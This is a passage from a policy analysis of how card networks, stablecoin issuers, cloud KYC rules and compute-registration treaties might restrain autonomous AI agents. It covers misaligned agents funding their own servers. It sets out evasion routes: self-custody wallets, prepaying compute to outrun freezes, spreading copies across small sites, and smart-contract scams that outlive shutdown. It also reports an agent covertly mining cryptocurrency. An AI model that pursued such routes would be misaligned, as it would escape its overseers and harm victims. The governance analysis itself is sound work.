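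The next most useful feature is revocation, which works at several levels. Cancelling one instruction stops one set of purchases. Blocking a token stops one customer's card from working with that agent. Removing an agent's provider from Visa's registry should stop all of the provider's agents on Visa's network, including legitimate ones, so Visa would probably hesitate to remove a large provider over one customer's agent. None of these steps shuts down a server that the agent has already paid for.

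The schemes have no shared list of agents they have refused. If Visa removed a company's agent for fraud, the company could apply to Mastercard, which might not know about the removal. Ant's framework is meant to let networks share which agents are trusted. It could also be used to share expulsions, which would do more to limit a bad agent, but the networks would need rules for sharing accusations about named companies and a way for those companies to contest them.

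Both schemes also leave out income, because they check only money going out. An agent could sell software or run a scam, collect the proceeds in an account in its sponsor's name, and present a mandate only when it wanted to spend them. Even then, it would need a mandate only on the card networks, which it could avoid by paying from a self-custody wallet. Gong expects agents to experiment first in decentralised finance, where software can trade from a wallet without opening an account, and later in ordinary finance, where an institution has to vet them before they start.

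### Cost, privacy and who writes the rules

The industry's main argument for the checks is that shops now have to choose between blocking useful agents and accepting unknown ones. Visa designed its protocol to need few changes to a shop's website, and an executive, Birwadker, described it to VentureBeat as "no-code functionality". Agent companies have more to do. Connecting to Visa's test system takes about ten business days, and they must then meet certification, passkey and security requirements. Gong weighs what agents save in searching and paying against the cost of verifying them. On that view, heavy checks make sense for a $10,000 order but may cost more than they are worth for a $5 one.

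Privacy depends on which scheme a customer uses. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes Verifiable Intent as sharing only the minimum that each party needs. This also limits what Mastercard could do about accumulation, because it could add up an agent's payments and see who received them but would have to infer from the seller's name that a payment had bought computing power. Under Cybersource's guide, each instruction must include more data, including the customer's internet address and details of her device, and the developer may add the words she typed to the agent. Those words would help to settle a dispute, but they would also reveal to a payments company why she was buying something, which card payments have not usually done.

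Private companies also decide who may take part. Visa's form asks for a company name and a business identifier, so a person who runs an open-weight agent at home for harmless purposes has no obvious place in the register. That person will probably let the agent use an ordinary card, which adds to the honest card use that hides unregistered agents. PYMNTS doubts that one company's framework can become the industry standard. Mastercard has tried to address this by publishing the specification as open source, basing it on existing public standards and designing it to work on other payment networks.

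Open code does not settle who sets the limits. Both networks earn fees on the payments they approve, so a low default ceiling on agent spending would cost them money. They have good reasons to refuse payments the customer never authorised, because someone has to bear the loss, but much less reason to refuse authorised ones, even if the agent is building up more computing power than the customer realises. A regulator would probably have to set a low ceiling.

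## Blockchain wallets and stablecoins held by agents

Card networks' budgets don't apply to an agent that pays from a self-custody wallet, because the payment doesn't go through a bank or card network. To create such a wallet, a program picks a very large random number as the secret key and calculates from it an address where others can send money. To spend the money, the program signs a transfer with the key. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and the balance, then add the transfer to a public record. This check doesn't require a name or show whether a person or a program signed.

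An agent can open a self-custodied, or "unhosted", wallet itself, so no institution checks the customer as a bank would. New addresses also cost almost nothing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reports in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) that North Korean hackers moved the proceeds of one theft, nearly $1.46 billion, through more than 125,000 wallets. An agent with a wallet still needs people who will pay it in cryptocurrency and sellers who will accept that currency.

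### The case that wallets make agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that this access creates kinds of harm that ordinary money does not. Nobody can halt or reverse a transfer without controlling most of the network's computers, and blockchain addresses don't include their owners' names. They also point to smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Usually, not even the person who wrote a smart contract can change it after publishing it.

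Agents that hold blockchain wallets and stablecoins could cause harm through autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that a misaligned agent could trade and spend without anyone being able to stop it, as long as it avoids exchanges and other places where people still have control. Anonymity means that the authorities may be unable to link harmful transfers to a particular agent, or even to notice that an agent made them. Automaticity means that a contract can guarantee payment, which can attract suppliers who would never trust the buyer. A seller of computing power might not know that its customer is an agent.

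In one example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Switching off the agent would not remove the contract, which could go on collecting money from new victims. The income would no longer depend on any particular machine, and a surviving copy of the agent with the right key could collect it.

Some of the cited incidents involved losses. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after receiving a planted command. No bank could reverse either payment, because the agents held their money outside the banking system, which also protects it from the authorities. The incident closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted happened at Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they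 were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

Marino and Juels discuss the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents can operate at greater scale, make errors, and develop intermediate goals of their own. Agents also have less need for ordinary money, a difference that seems more important here. A human thief eventually needs it for rent and food, and usually has to get it from someone who will exchange cryptocurrency. An agent's main expense is computing power, some of which it can buy directly with cryptocurrency. People can sometimes avoid exchanging cryptocurrency too. FATF describes North Korean organisations using a stablecoin in deals for military equipment and copper, though it says data on such direct purchases remain limited.

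They also concede that the blockchain is less lawless than they imply in their main argument. Exchanges identify customers, the public record helps investigators, and the Ethereum network has reversed transactions at least once. Most of the remedies they propose depend on these exceptions.

### Payment protocols for agents

The new payment protocols give agents more places to spend the money in their wallets. With x402, which the exchange Coinbase started, a website answers an agent's request with the web's "payment required" code and instructions that software can read. The agent pays in a stablecoin and repeats the request. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that the buyer and seller need no earlier billing relationship. This is convenient for a purchase worth a few cents, but it skips opening an account, which is when a seller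 would normally ask who the customer is.

The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, also lets an agent set money aside once and draw on it as it uses a service. Mao and colleagues consider it the most mature of these systems. They found that, as of early 2026, x402 was in early use and not yet standardised, and Google's AP2 had no widely adopted implementation.

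ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, is meant to help agents identify one another. Gong describes it as a set of registries for agents, whereas Mao and colleagues say it includes spending limits, a way to revoke an agent's authority, and rules that distinguish agents from people. Either version would help a seller that chose to check it, but an agent could still use an ordinary address without registering.

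Reliable figures for payments between agents are hard to find. Mao and colleagues report more than $3 million on a platform called Virtuals, but that figure comes from the people proposing a related standard and nobody has audited it. At the early 2024 price, $3 million would rent about 120 H100s for a year. The figure leaves out agents on other platforms and agents that nobody has recognised as agents. Even for transfers between self-custody wallets in general, FATF abandoned an attempt to estimate the total because the data companies' numbers disagreed too much.

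### Who can still refuse

The issuer of a stablecoin has the most direct power over a wallet. Issuers such as Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC) control the smart contracts that record who holds their coins. If an issuer adds an agent's address to a deny-list, the contract rejects every transfer of its coin to or from that address, even though the agent still has the secret key. The issuer can also destroy the coins there and issue new ones to someone else. It needs neither the key nor the holder's name to do this.

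Central issuers can freeze the stablecoins they issue, and these coins are likely to be a large part of the money that agents hold. FATF puts the total value of stablecoins at $316 billion in October 2025, with 95% of that in coins backed by ordinary currencies, which usually have a central issuer. The payment protocols for agents also mostly use stablecoins. Marino and Juels's general claim that nobody can freeze a blockchain account is therefore wrong for much of this money.

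Criminals keep using stablecoins despite the risk of a freeze. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, attributed 84% of the $154 billion in illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025 to stablecoins, according to FATF. Criminals may value a steady price enough to risk an occasional freeze, or they may expect to spend the money first. FATF also warns that freezes of Iranian-linked addresses in mid-2025 may push their owners towards stablecoins that nobody can freeze. It does not report how much issuers have frozen in total or how long they take, so it is unknown how much freezes deter criminals.

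One of its cases suggests how late a freeze can come. A licensed payment firm in Singapore found that two of its customers' wallets had received $5.9 million and $250,000 in USDT from an outside wallet linked to terrorist financing. The issuer had put the outside wallet on its deny-list, but listed wallets cannot send coins, so the $6.15 million must have left before the issuer acted. Because the firm that received the money knew its customers, the authorities could still ask it about them.

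Exchanges are the next point of control. They have to identify their customers, and FATF expects them to record who is sending and receiving money even when one side uses a self-custody wallet. Singapore goes further and expects exchanges to consider allowing transfers only to wallets that customers have proved they own, which would stop customers from paying an agent directly from their exchange accounts. These rules limit an agent less if its suppliers accept coins, because it then has less need for ordinary money.

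A hosted wallet firm keeps the secret key for its users, so it can refuse to sign a payment. Marino and Juels recommend safeguards such as spending limits and wallets that need a second signature from a person. A misaligned agent cannot remove these safeguards by itself if a firm or a person holds one of the keys. If the agent holds the only key, a limit in its own software may not stop it, because it could create a new wallet and move the money there. OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, lets the model either control the keys directly or sign with authority that someone else has delegated.

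Sellers can also decline coins or ask for identification before accepting them. Whether sellers of computing power do so depends on the customer checks in that market.

### What American law and FATF require

In the United States, the GENIUS Act turns issuers' power to freeze stablecoins into a legal duty, though the detailed rules are unfinished. The Act became law on 18 July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027. It allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the country. Money Laundering News' *Treasury's Proposed Rule Brings Stablecoin Issuers Into the BSA Framework* (2026) explains that the Act requires issuers to be able to block and freeze transactions and to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy coins.

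FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury offices that enforce anti-money-laundering laws and sanctions respectively, proposed the detailed rules in April 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that an issuer would have to be able to freeze coins both in the primary market, where customers buy coins from the issuer or redeem them, and in the secondary market, where people trade coins among themselves. Issuers could choose the technical method.

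Stablecoin issuers' duty to look for suspicious activity would be much narrower than their duty to freeze coins. The Paypers' *US stablecoin issuers face BSA AML rules under GENIUS Act* reports that issuers would have to file reports on suspicious dealings of $5,000 or more in the primary market. According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, FinCEN did not propose a separate programme for monitoring the secondary market. An agent that receives coins from a customer and pays them to a seller deals only in the secondary market. The issuer would have to freeze the agent's balance under a court order but would have no general duty to find it.

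In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a final rule under the Act covering matters such as reserves, capital and redemption. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*, it leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), from early November, still lists the Treasury's rules as proposals. As of April, the Treasury wanted them to take effect 12 months after it completes them (Mayer Brown, 2026), so they are unlikely to apply before late 2027.

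From July 2028, exchanges and similar firms will not be allowed to deal in stablecoins that do not comply with the GENIUS Act, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). That should make it harder to use foreign coins whose issuers ignore American orders. The ban may not cover coins that nobody can freeze, because the Act defines a payment stablecoin as one whose issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount, and a coin run by software, with no issuer to redeem it, does not seem to fit.

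FATF, whose recommendations guide national laws, does not count the makers of self-custody wallets as financial businesses unless they also move or exchange money for others. Its standards place duties on intermediaries, so they generally don't cover a transfer between two self-custody wallets. FATF still asks governments to assess the risk and respond in proportion. Some governments limit how much an exchange's customers can send to such wallets, and some refuse to license platforms that allow these transfers. Refusing licenses would do the most to isolate an agent's wallet, but it would also cut off people who lawfully hold their own coins.

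### One balance, from receipt to freeze

Suppose an unregistered agent sells a firm a software licence that does not exist, and the firm pays $20,000 in a stablecoin. The agent uses the money to rent a server with eight H100s, which costs $3,830 a week at the early 2024 price. The issuer can see the transfer on the public record, but it looks like any other payment. About a week later, the firm realises that the licence is worthless and calls the police, who trace the address and ask the issuer to freeze it.

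The result depends on when the issuer acts and how the agent pays. In the table, the agent makes its first payment the day after it receives the money. It then either pays every seven days or buys 36 days of server time at once.

| When the issuer freezes the address | Agent pays weekly | Agent pays for 36 days at once |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | $20,000 frozen, no server | $20,000 frozen, no server |
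| Day 3 | $16,170 frozen, one week paid | $300 frozen, 36 days paid |
| Day 10 | $12,340 frozen, two weeks paid | $300 frozen, 36 days paid |
| Day 30 | $850 frozen, five weeks paid | $300 frozen, 36 days paid |

If the agent pays weekly and the issuer freezes the agent's address on day 10, the firm may recover more than half of its money, and the agent loses its server within days unless it has other income. If the agent pays in advance, the freeze achieves almost nothing because the server company already has the money. Freezing the company's address would punish a seller that may have done nothing wrong, so the police would have to ask the company to close the server instead.

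Freezing agents' money before they spend it works like a fall in the population's income. In the starting case of the growth table, a 10% fall was enough to stop the growth. Where income is twice the rent, as it may be for agents that steal, issuers would have to freeze about 44% of it in time to stop the growth. Victims can report thefts, which gives the issuer a chance to learn of the address.

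FATF reports that stablecoin issuers typically block a wallet after law enforcement contacts them or after a government puts the wallet on a sanctions list. A misaligned agent that earned its money by selling a genuine product would leave no victim and would prompt neither action.

With an allow-list, the coin's contract would accept only addresses whose owners a bank or other approved firm had already identified. A Swiss institution plans to issue a coin in Swiss francs on this basis, including for self-custody wallets. In the example, the firm's $20,000 payment would fail because the agent's address was not on the list, even if nobody had discovered the fraud. An allow-list would burden every honest holder, and FATF warns that people who value their privacy may leave. FATF also mentions daily limits on each address, which would do little alone because an agent can create as many addresses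 as it likes, but could work together with an allow-list.

### Who the customer is

An allow-list still needs a name for each address. If the shopkeeper opens a wallet with a hosting firm and lets her agent use it, she is the customer. If the agent creates its own key, the candidates include the person who started the agent, the company whose servers it runs on, the developer of its model, and whoever first sent it money. The agent cannot be the customer because it is not a legal person.

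In Gong's view, the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when software decides to make the payment. That fits the shopkeeper's agent well. But he also describes how one transaction may depend on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each controlled by a different party. An exchange would still have to decide which of these parties to identify. Ramil and colleagues would settle this in advance by having a human sign a time-limited grant of authority to the agent, so the exchange would identify the signer. An agent whose owner has died, or that never had a meaningful owner, would have no current signature, and an exchange could refuse it for that reason.

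FATF's approach largely avoids the question of what an agent legally is by placing the duty to identify customers on whoever runs the service. The duty applies to businesses that exchange, transfer or safeguard cryptocurrency for others. In decentralised finance, it can fall on anyone who keeps control or sufficient influence over a service, even if the service appears to have no owner. A firm that hosts agents' wallets or settles their payments would therefore have to find out who is behind the agents or turn them away. Such a firm has a known address and can stop a payment, but it may know only what the user tells it.

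A harder case is a company that runs an agent on its servers but does not handle payments. FATF calls a wallet unhosted only when the user has exclusive control over its keys. A company that stores the agent's key on its machine may be able to read it, so control is arguably not exclusive. A regulator could use that argument to require customer checks by firms that host agents. The firms could answer that they rent out machines and do not safeguard anyone's money. FATF's definition does not clearly settle the dispute.

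### When there is no operator

The argument fails if nobody runs the service. FATF accepts that where no person has control or sufficient influence, there may be no one who meets its definition. But it adds that many services are "decentralised in name only", so regulators should look for the people in charge before concluding that there are none.

The wallet has no operator by design, and the agent using it may not have one either. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network, that lets developers run agents on a network of machines with protected hardware. No single host would then be an obvious target for a shutdown order. The developer who deployed the agent may still be answerable for it, but might be hard to find and unable to stop it.

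Investigators can trace the money until it reaches a party with a legal duty, such as an exchange or a licensed payment firm. While the money stays in the wallet, only the coin's issuer can act. The proposed American rules would require issuers to obey orders about such wallets but would not require them to search for such wallets. If the coin has no issuer, only the seller can act.

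## Customer checks for cloud computing

When an agent runs its own copy of a model, the seller that can still restrict it is usually a cloud company. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they know how many chips each customer uses, and they can cut a customer off at any time. American law did not require them to verify their customers' identities when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed giving them a version of the banks' KYC duty.

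Their main worries were that Chinese firms could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, and that the government could not see who was building the most powerful models. Agents appear only in a footnote about a hypothetical AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. The footnote recommends that sellers make sure whoever gets compute is a legitimate legal entity.

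### How the 2023 scheme would work

The seller would have to identify any customer whose project would use about as much computing as training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation done by a chip. A seller can estimate the total from the type of chip and the hours billed, without looking at the customer's code or data.

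The customer would provide its company registration, its directors, and the names, birth dates and home addresses of its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. The seller would check these against government registers, and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer was subletting it. Warnings would go off when the customer's use reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The seller might also report customers whose money had no clear source, and they could lose access if they did not explain it. An agent funded by fraud would have trouble doing so, but this would matter only if its use came near the threshold.

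Egan and Heim prefer customer checks to controls on selling chips, because a seller can cut off access to a rented chip but can't recall an exported one. The checks have mostly the same weaknesses as those in banking. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their payments to avoid the reports, and Congress later made this a crime. Egan and Heim expect customers to split large computing projects in the same way. They want sellers to share information, perhaps using cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers their lists have in common, but competition law may restrict this. Banking history also suggests that reporting rules have little effect without penalties, since few banks filed the required reports from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

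They later suggest that the government could ask for a light identity check on every cloud customer and fully investigate only the largest. This suggestion matters more for agents than the threshold does.

### The draft rule and its successors

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted a rule similar to the light check. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes for foreign customers, whatever the size of the order. They would also have to report transactions in which a customer trained a large model that "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Running an existing model would not trigger a report.

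The identification duty came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting duty from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finished or withdrawn the rule since. Even if it finished the rule, sellers would still have the problem of finding out which customers were foreign, and an agent using an American's name would not count as a foreign customer.

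Congress has approached the question through export controls. In January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That wording might cover a rogue agent, though the sponsors had China in mind. The Senate had not passed the bill by November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A milder bill from June, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

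Commerce then acted under its existing powers. On 16 November 2026, it issued a rule that takes effect before public comment. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to give a company headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The limit counts linked data centres together and includes compute supplied through a third party (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). The rule also requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

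CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* reports that such rentals were legal before, and that data centres that already had these customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The law professor Liu Han-Wei told CNA that knowing your customer "becomes a condition of access to the hardware". Egan and Heim had suggested that the United States could eventually enforce customer checks abroad in this way, by threatening to withhold chips. But under the rule, data centres look for links to particular countries, and an agent with no headquarters has no such links.

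By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add further measures to the annual defence bill, including limits on Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, but the bill had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). None of these measures, as written, would require an American company to ask who is renting a single server. A Chinese buyer may face a stricter standard, because a January 2026 rule makes "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" against unauthorised remote users a condition for exporting some chips to China (Federal Register, 2026).

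It is harder to establish what checks cloud companies make voluntarily. Egan and Heim guessed that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through a sales team, which might do something like know-your-customer (KYC) checks to make sure the company got paid. They also guessed that companies probably tried to spot one customer posing as several, to enforce their terms of service. The forum user who rented three servers unchecked in 2024 is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with companies checking customers more closely when they owe more. Nvidia has also set a limit, which again concerns nationality. It told buyers in November that it would stop selling chips to those who rent more than half of theirs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit.

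### What one copy of a model needs

Whether any of these thresholds matters to an agent depends on how much hardware it takes to run a model that already exists. The limiting factor is usually memory. A server has to hold all of the model's weights, or parameters, in the fast memory attached to the chips, with some room to work in. If the working room adds about 20%, which is an assumption, then

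memory = parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.2

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. With one byte per parameter, the model needs about 1,200 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a copy needs 15 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. Storing each parameter in half a byte lets the model fit on one server, with some loss of quality. The table uses the early 2024 rent of $2.85 per chip per hour.

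| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory | H100s to rent | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 0.5 | 72 GB | 1 | $2.85 | $25,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 0.5 | 600 GB | 8 | $22.80 | $200,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | 1,200 GB | 16 | $45.60 | $399,000 |
| 2 trillion parameters | 1 | 2,400 GB | 32 | $91.20 | $799,000 |

Chip rental prices have changed since then, but a lower price would only make the copies cheaper to run. At $2 an hour per chip, the 16 chips would cost $32 an hour. Newer open models may be larger than Kimi K2, and the copies that Greenblatt and Wijk imagined would need 64 to 160 chips.

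For comparison, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory proposals often cite thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a whole training run or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster's capacity. An H100 does at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so one chip would need about 2.8 million hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A copy of the trillion-parameter model running on 16 chips would take 20 years. The November rule's 12 million units equal about 758 H100s, at 15,840 units each.

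| Line | In H100s | What it would take to reach it at 16 chips per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP in total | 2.8 million chip-hours | One copy running for 20 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | About 101,000 | About 6,300 copies |
| November 2026 rule | About 758 | 48 copies |
| Proposed treaty (below) | More than 16 | A second copy |

A single agent therefore falls far below the training thresholds. Renting the compute to run one copy of Kimi K2 for a year costs less than 1% of the $50 million that Egan and Heim estimate it cost to train GPT-4. They deliberately set their threshold to catch a handful of developers, each able to afford the paperwork, and their paper does not cover running models.

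A large population would use far more compute in total, and the seller in Egan and Heim's scheme adds up use over time. The 1,400 copies in the starting case of the growth table, with eight chips each, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days if they all used one seller and appeared to be a single customer. The seller would have trouble telling from chip-hours alone whether that customer was training a model or running one, though Egan and Heim suggest that how the chips are networked may help.

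For agents, a better threshold would be one server rented for more than a week or two, with an identity check and a limit on how many servers each customer can rent across all sellers. If the limit were ten, the 1,400 copies would need 140 identified customers. A determined fraudster could still supply 140 identities, but that would be harder than supplying one. The checks would also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 to comply with rules against financial crime. Cloud companies have fewer customers for AI chips than banks have for accounts, so they should spend far less, but this threshold would require them to check more than a handful of customers.

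### Registering every cluster above sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a treaty with a far lower threshold. Every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be registered with a coalition of states led by the United States and China, which would monitor each cluster's use. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how the definition of these clusters works and why MIRI had to change it.

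Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job over any network. The original definition measured only computing speed. MIRI then considered how a developer could secretly train a model across thousands of small sites, each below the threshold and processing part of the data. The treaty already forbade this, but the post concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", and the owner of any one site could deny being part of a network.

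MIRI responded by counting memory too, so a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would need registering even if its chips are slow. MIRI built a simulator and estimated that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The estimates extrapolate from smaller published experiments, and nobody has tried training at that scale over the internet.

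The memory limit works better for restricting agents than the original limit did, although MIRI adopted it for another reason. Running a model takes a lot of memory and comparatively little computing speed, so a limit on speed alone would let an owner run several copies at one site on slow chips with plenty of memory. Under the memory limit, a site below the threshold can hold only one copy of Kimi K2 at one byte per parameter.

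Many small sites are a bigger problem with agents than with training. Secret training needs tens of thousands of sites that keep exchanging results, and MIRI expects this to give the operation away. Technicians have to visit each site, and the treaty would protect any who reported it. Inspectors who found one site might trace its traffic to the others. Copies of an agent can each work alone, so a hundred of them on a hundred sites have no shared computing job to detect and perhaps no staff who know anything. Only the first step of MIRI's plan, in which governments find and track nearly all existing chips, would work about as well against agents as against training. But for every million H100-equivalents in the world, missing 1% would leave 10,000, which is the population size that METR's team disagreed about.

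MIRI chose a line that ordinary people would not cross by accident, since few households own 16 H100s. Small organisations are more likely to cross it. A university department with three eight-chip H100 servers would be over the line, and so would a hospital that bought the same servers to run a model on its own patients' records. Newer chips make the line easier to cross. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so an organisation could cross the line by buying one machine.

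If registration and monitoring cost an owner $50,000 a year, an invented figure, a department that owned 24 H100s would pay about 8% of what it would cost to rent them for a year (about $600,000). For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the cost would be negligible. People who rent would have less to do, because the data centre would already be registered, but inspectors could look into what they ran. Such inspections would go further than Egan and Heim's proposal, which was to count chip-hours without examining customers' code or data, partly because they expected a backlash from industry.

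Only states could enforce such a threshold, and they would need to agree on it first. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could order inspections, at random or on suspicion, but no such treaty exists. A single country could adopt the threshold for its own territory. This would cover its own data centres, but the country would lose most of the tracking of chips abroad.

### How firmly compute limits an agent

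Arbel and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both rely heavily on the idea that an agent needs compute. This is true, and an ordinary office computer cannot hold a trillion-parameter model. But the amount of compute depends on the model. The 120-billion-parameter model in the table fits on one chip, and developers keep making smaller models more capable. Egan and Heim, and Al Ramiah and colleagues, want regulators to revise training thresholds for this reason, and any threshold for running models would need revising too.

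An agent that pays a model provider for each call rents no AI chips, so no compute threshold would cover it. The cloud company's customer is the provider, a legitimate business that would pass a check. A duty to identify buyers of compute would therefore reach only agents that run their own models, unless it also applied to companies that sell a model's output, including those that host open-weight models.

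Resale raises a similar problem, because the company that owns the chips may not know who is using them. Regulators have at least recognized this problem. The 2024 draft covered foreign resellers, and the November rule counts compute that a Chinese company gets through a third party. Both make a company responsible for checks that it can pass down the chain to the last seller, the only one that deals with the user. A small reseller has as little reason to ask questions as any other seller, unless its supplier threatens to stop supplying it.

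The November rule has changed the outlook for foreign sellers since 2024, when Wijk expected some countries to keep looser rules to attract business. American chips are valuable enough that Singapore and Malaysia both responded by promising cooperation or telling their data centres to comply, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The pressure also hurts people who have nothing to do with smuggling. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He says the rule also affects research institutes and telecoms firms that want their own chips. American-owned companies are exempt if they report their shipments. Washington would have to use the same leverage again to make foreign sellers check for agents,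 and it has not shown any wish to.

A condition on new sales does not apply to chips already sold, and published figures suggest that even the manufacturer's records do not show where those chips are. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8% to 22% after American export controls took effect, according to NDTV Profit, while Head Topics reports that only 1% of the chips are in use there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that most of these chips never enter the country because the seller ships them straight to the final destination. The gap therefore shows that a billing address is a poor guide to a chip's location, but it does not measure smuggling.

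Inspections have not settled whether chips were diverted either. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, and one of them, a data-centre company, had its chips checked on site that June. In November 2026 American officials still suspected that some of the chips in the company's $12 billion of deals had gone to China. The company says its business is lawful. If investigators cannot quickly account for purchases worth billions, they are unlikely to notice a missing server. I am more confident of that than of any estimate of how many chips have been diverted, since neither the billing figures nor this case provides one.

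The Chip Security Act, one of the measures meant for the defence bill, would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips. Tracking would help to build the register that MIRI wants, but it would not stop an agent from using chips in a permitted location, because the software reports where a chip is and not whose program it is running.

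Customer checks don't stop an intruder who takes over a real customer's account, because that customer's identity is already verified. The size of large models offers some protection, since a thief who wants to run a trillion-parameter model has to find a victim with at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, and the victim loses the use of it or gets a bill for $3,830 a week. Sellers could help customers notice the theft sooner by asking them to confirm an account's first order for AI chips. Egan and Heim want sellers to watch for use that doesn't match a customer's stated purpose, but only for customers near the training threshold.

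## Shell companies and false identities: how existing checks fare against people

To open its own account, an AI agent must pass an identity check or find someone to pass it on its behalf. People with something to hide have done both for decades, and their experience is the best available evidence of how agents would fare. Much of that evidence concerns shell companies, which are registered companies with little or no business of their own. A shell company can hold a bank account that an agent cannot open itself, and investigators may never learn who controls the company.

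FATF's rules require countries to ensure that the authorities can find a company's beneficial owner. In practice, this depends on corporate service providers, firms that set up and sell companies, usually for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Providers are supposed to collect proof of the customer's identity. If they don't, the police often have no other source for it.

### Asking for an untraceable company by email

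In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers follow the rule. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company, gave reasons such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents he would need. They randomly varied what each email revealed about the consultant to see which details changed the answers.

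Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Of all the emails sent, including those that got no reply, roughly one in twelve led to an offer of an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues use the term "Dodgy Shopping Count" for the average number of approaches a customer needs to get such an offer. A higher count means providers are harder to fool or tempt.

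| What the email suggested | Count, international sample | Count, US sample |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary consultant from a low-risk country | 11.5 | 9 |
| A risk of corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
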